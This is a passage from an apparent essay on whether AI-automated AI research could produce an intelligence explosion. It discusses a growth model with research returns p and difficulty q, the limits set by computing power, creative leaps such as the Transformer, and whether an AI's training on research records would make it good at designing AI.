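Here R is the amount of research. p measures how much extra research helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. q measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. If AI does all the research, and better algorithms increase R in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(p − q).

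Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If p is greater than q by 0.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and in principle infinitely many doublings would fit into eight years. If p is smaller than q by 0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. In that case, AI could do all the research, much faster than people did, and still not start an explosion.

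Creative leaps affect q in this model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The comparison is a response to several researchers' view that agents have so far found only the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents could make rapid progress at first and slow down as the easy improvements ran out. Inventing a new design like the Transformer is more like finding another tree, because it offers a fresh supply of easy improvements. A machine that never had such ideas would face a higher q, but it might still reach strong AI if existing designs could be improved enough.

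Better algorithms may also have to wait for more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, starts from the usual assumption that an AI system's capability is

C = A × T

where T is the computing power used to train it. With T fixed, doubling A would double C, and a machine could keep improving its successors on the same chips. But the paper accepts that past improvements in algorithms have mostly favoured large scales. It therefore considers an extreme alternative in which a better A helps only while T is larger than A. Automated research could then produce much better algorithms that brought little benefit until someone had built the data centres to use them.

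Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast whether AI capabilities will accelerate. For that purpose, p, q and the supply of chips may matter more than whether a machine makes a creative leap. A leap would not necessarily solve the problem either, since the Transformer became so valuable only because computing power kept growing.

### How well an AI might know AI

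Someone who accepts that strong AI needs a few leaps can still argue that AI design may be the subject an AI knows best. Researchers publish enormous quantities of papers and code, which language models train on. The researchers' employers can add records of failed experiments that outsiders never see to the training data. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At that scale, a company could soon have more recorded experience of AI research than any group of people could read.

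AI research also gives quick feedback, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers use the same measurements to judge systems and to improve them. Capabilities can therefore advance without a mature theory of why the methods work. A machine that learned from this feedback might come to know neural networks as well as Good's chess master knew positions that require some imagination from an amateur. Steps that look like creative leaps to people could then be routine for the machine.

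I think this is a strong reply to the claim that a machine would lack relevant experience, but deep experience has disadvantages too. Chen and colleagues' agents read the literature, and nearly all of them then used its dominant methods. In Bao and colleagues' study, the machine-learning researchers who stayed with their old topics after 2012 had less impact than those who moved. An AI trained on millions of experiments with Transformers would know a lot about improving Transformers, but that knowledge might not help it find a replacement.

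Being a neural network would not give a human-level AI insight into neural networks, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. Most of its experience would come from small experiments, because large training runs are expensive and few. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method could do worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. An AI that chose ideas by their results in small experiments would discard such a method.
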